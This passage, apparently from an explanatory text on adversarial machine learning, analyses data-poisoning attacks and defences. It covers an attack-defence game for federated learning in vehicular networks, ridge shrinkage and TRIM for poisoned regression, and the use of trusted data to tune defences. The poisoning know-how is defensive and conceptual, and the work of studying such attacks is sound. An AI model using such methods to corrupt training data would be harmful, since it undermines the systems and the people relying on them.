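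A defender may also have to decide whether a defence is worth using. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*. They consider vehicles that jointly train a neural network to recognise false safety messages through federated learning, in which the vehicles share their models but keep their raw data private. The attacker poisons the training data of some vehicles and later alters false messages so that the network accepts them.

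Let *s* be the attack's chance of success without the defence and *s′* the lower chance with it. Attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by *a*, and defending reduces the defender's payoff by *d*, both in the same units as success. The equilibrium depends on three thresholds: *s*, *s′* and the benefit of defending, *s* − *s′*.

| Costs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| *a* above *s* | No attack and no defence |
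| *a* below *s*, *d* above s − s′ | Attack, no defence |
| *a* below *s′*, *d* below s − s′ | Attack and defence |
| *a* between *s′* and *s*, *d* below s − s′ | Both sides randomise |

In the last case, the attacker attacks with probability d/(s − s′) and the defender defends with probability (s − a)/(s − s′). Each side's probability depends on the other side's cost. For example, with s = 0.8, s′ = 0.2, a = 0.5 and d = 0.3, both probabilities are one half. If the cost of defending, d, falls to 0.15, the defender still defends half the time, but the attacker attacks only a quarter of the time, and the defender's expected loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

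Sagduyu and colleagues found that their defence hardly affected accuracy on clean data, so *d* covers only the effort of running it. For a ridge penalty, *d* would also include the accuracy lost on clean data. In the weak direction above, a penalty of μ = 1 removed 99% of the coefficient.

### What the defender has to estimate

Every defence described here depends on something the defender may not know. To choose μ from the sensitivity bound, the learner needs the attacker's budget ε and a rough idea of the true coefficients. In the weak direction, the best penalty jumped from zero to infinity as the budget passed 0.1, so a small error in estimating the budget could lead the learner to choose the wrong penalty.

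The attacker's target also matters, because shrinkage corrects inflated coefficients but makes deflated ones worse. In the game with several learners, the implied penalty did not depend on the direction of the attack, and ridge regression did worse than plain least squares in some of the house-price tests.

To use TRIM, the learner has to estimate what share of the rows is contaminated. If the estimate is too low, some false rows must remain. If it is too high, TRIM discards honest rows, starting with those that fit worst. With the ten honest shops and no attack, a learner who set TRIM to keep only eight rows would lose at least one of the two airport shops. According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, most defences for regression assume that the defender knows the contaminated share, an assumption they consider unrealistic. A learner with trusted data could choose how many rows to keep the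 same way it chooses μ, by measuring each resulting model's error on the trusted rows.

The trusted rows have to be representative, because a set without airport shops would not reveal that the coefficient for airports has the wrong sign. The number of rows also limits which attacks the learner can detect. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, an average squared error measured on *m* trusted rows has a standard error of √(2/m) times its true value, which is 20% for 50 rows and 6% for 500. Fifty rows are therefore enough to expose an attack that multiplies the error by 60, but not one that raises it by 10%. The learner also has reason to keep the trusted rows secret, because an attacker who knows them can design false data around them.
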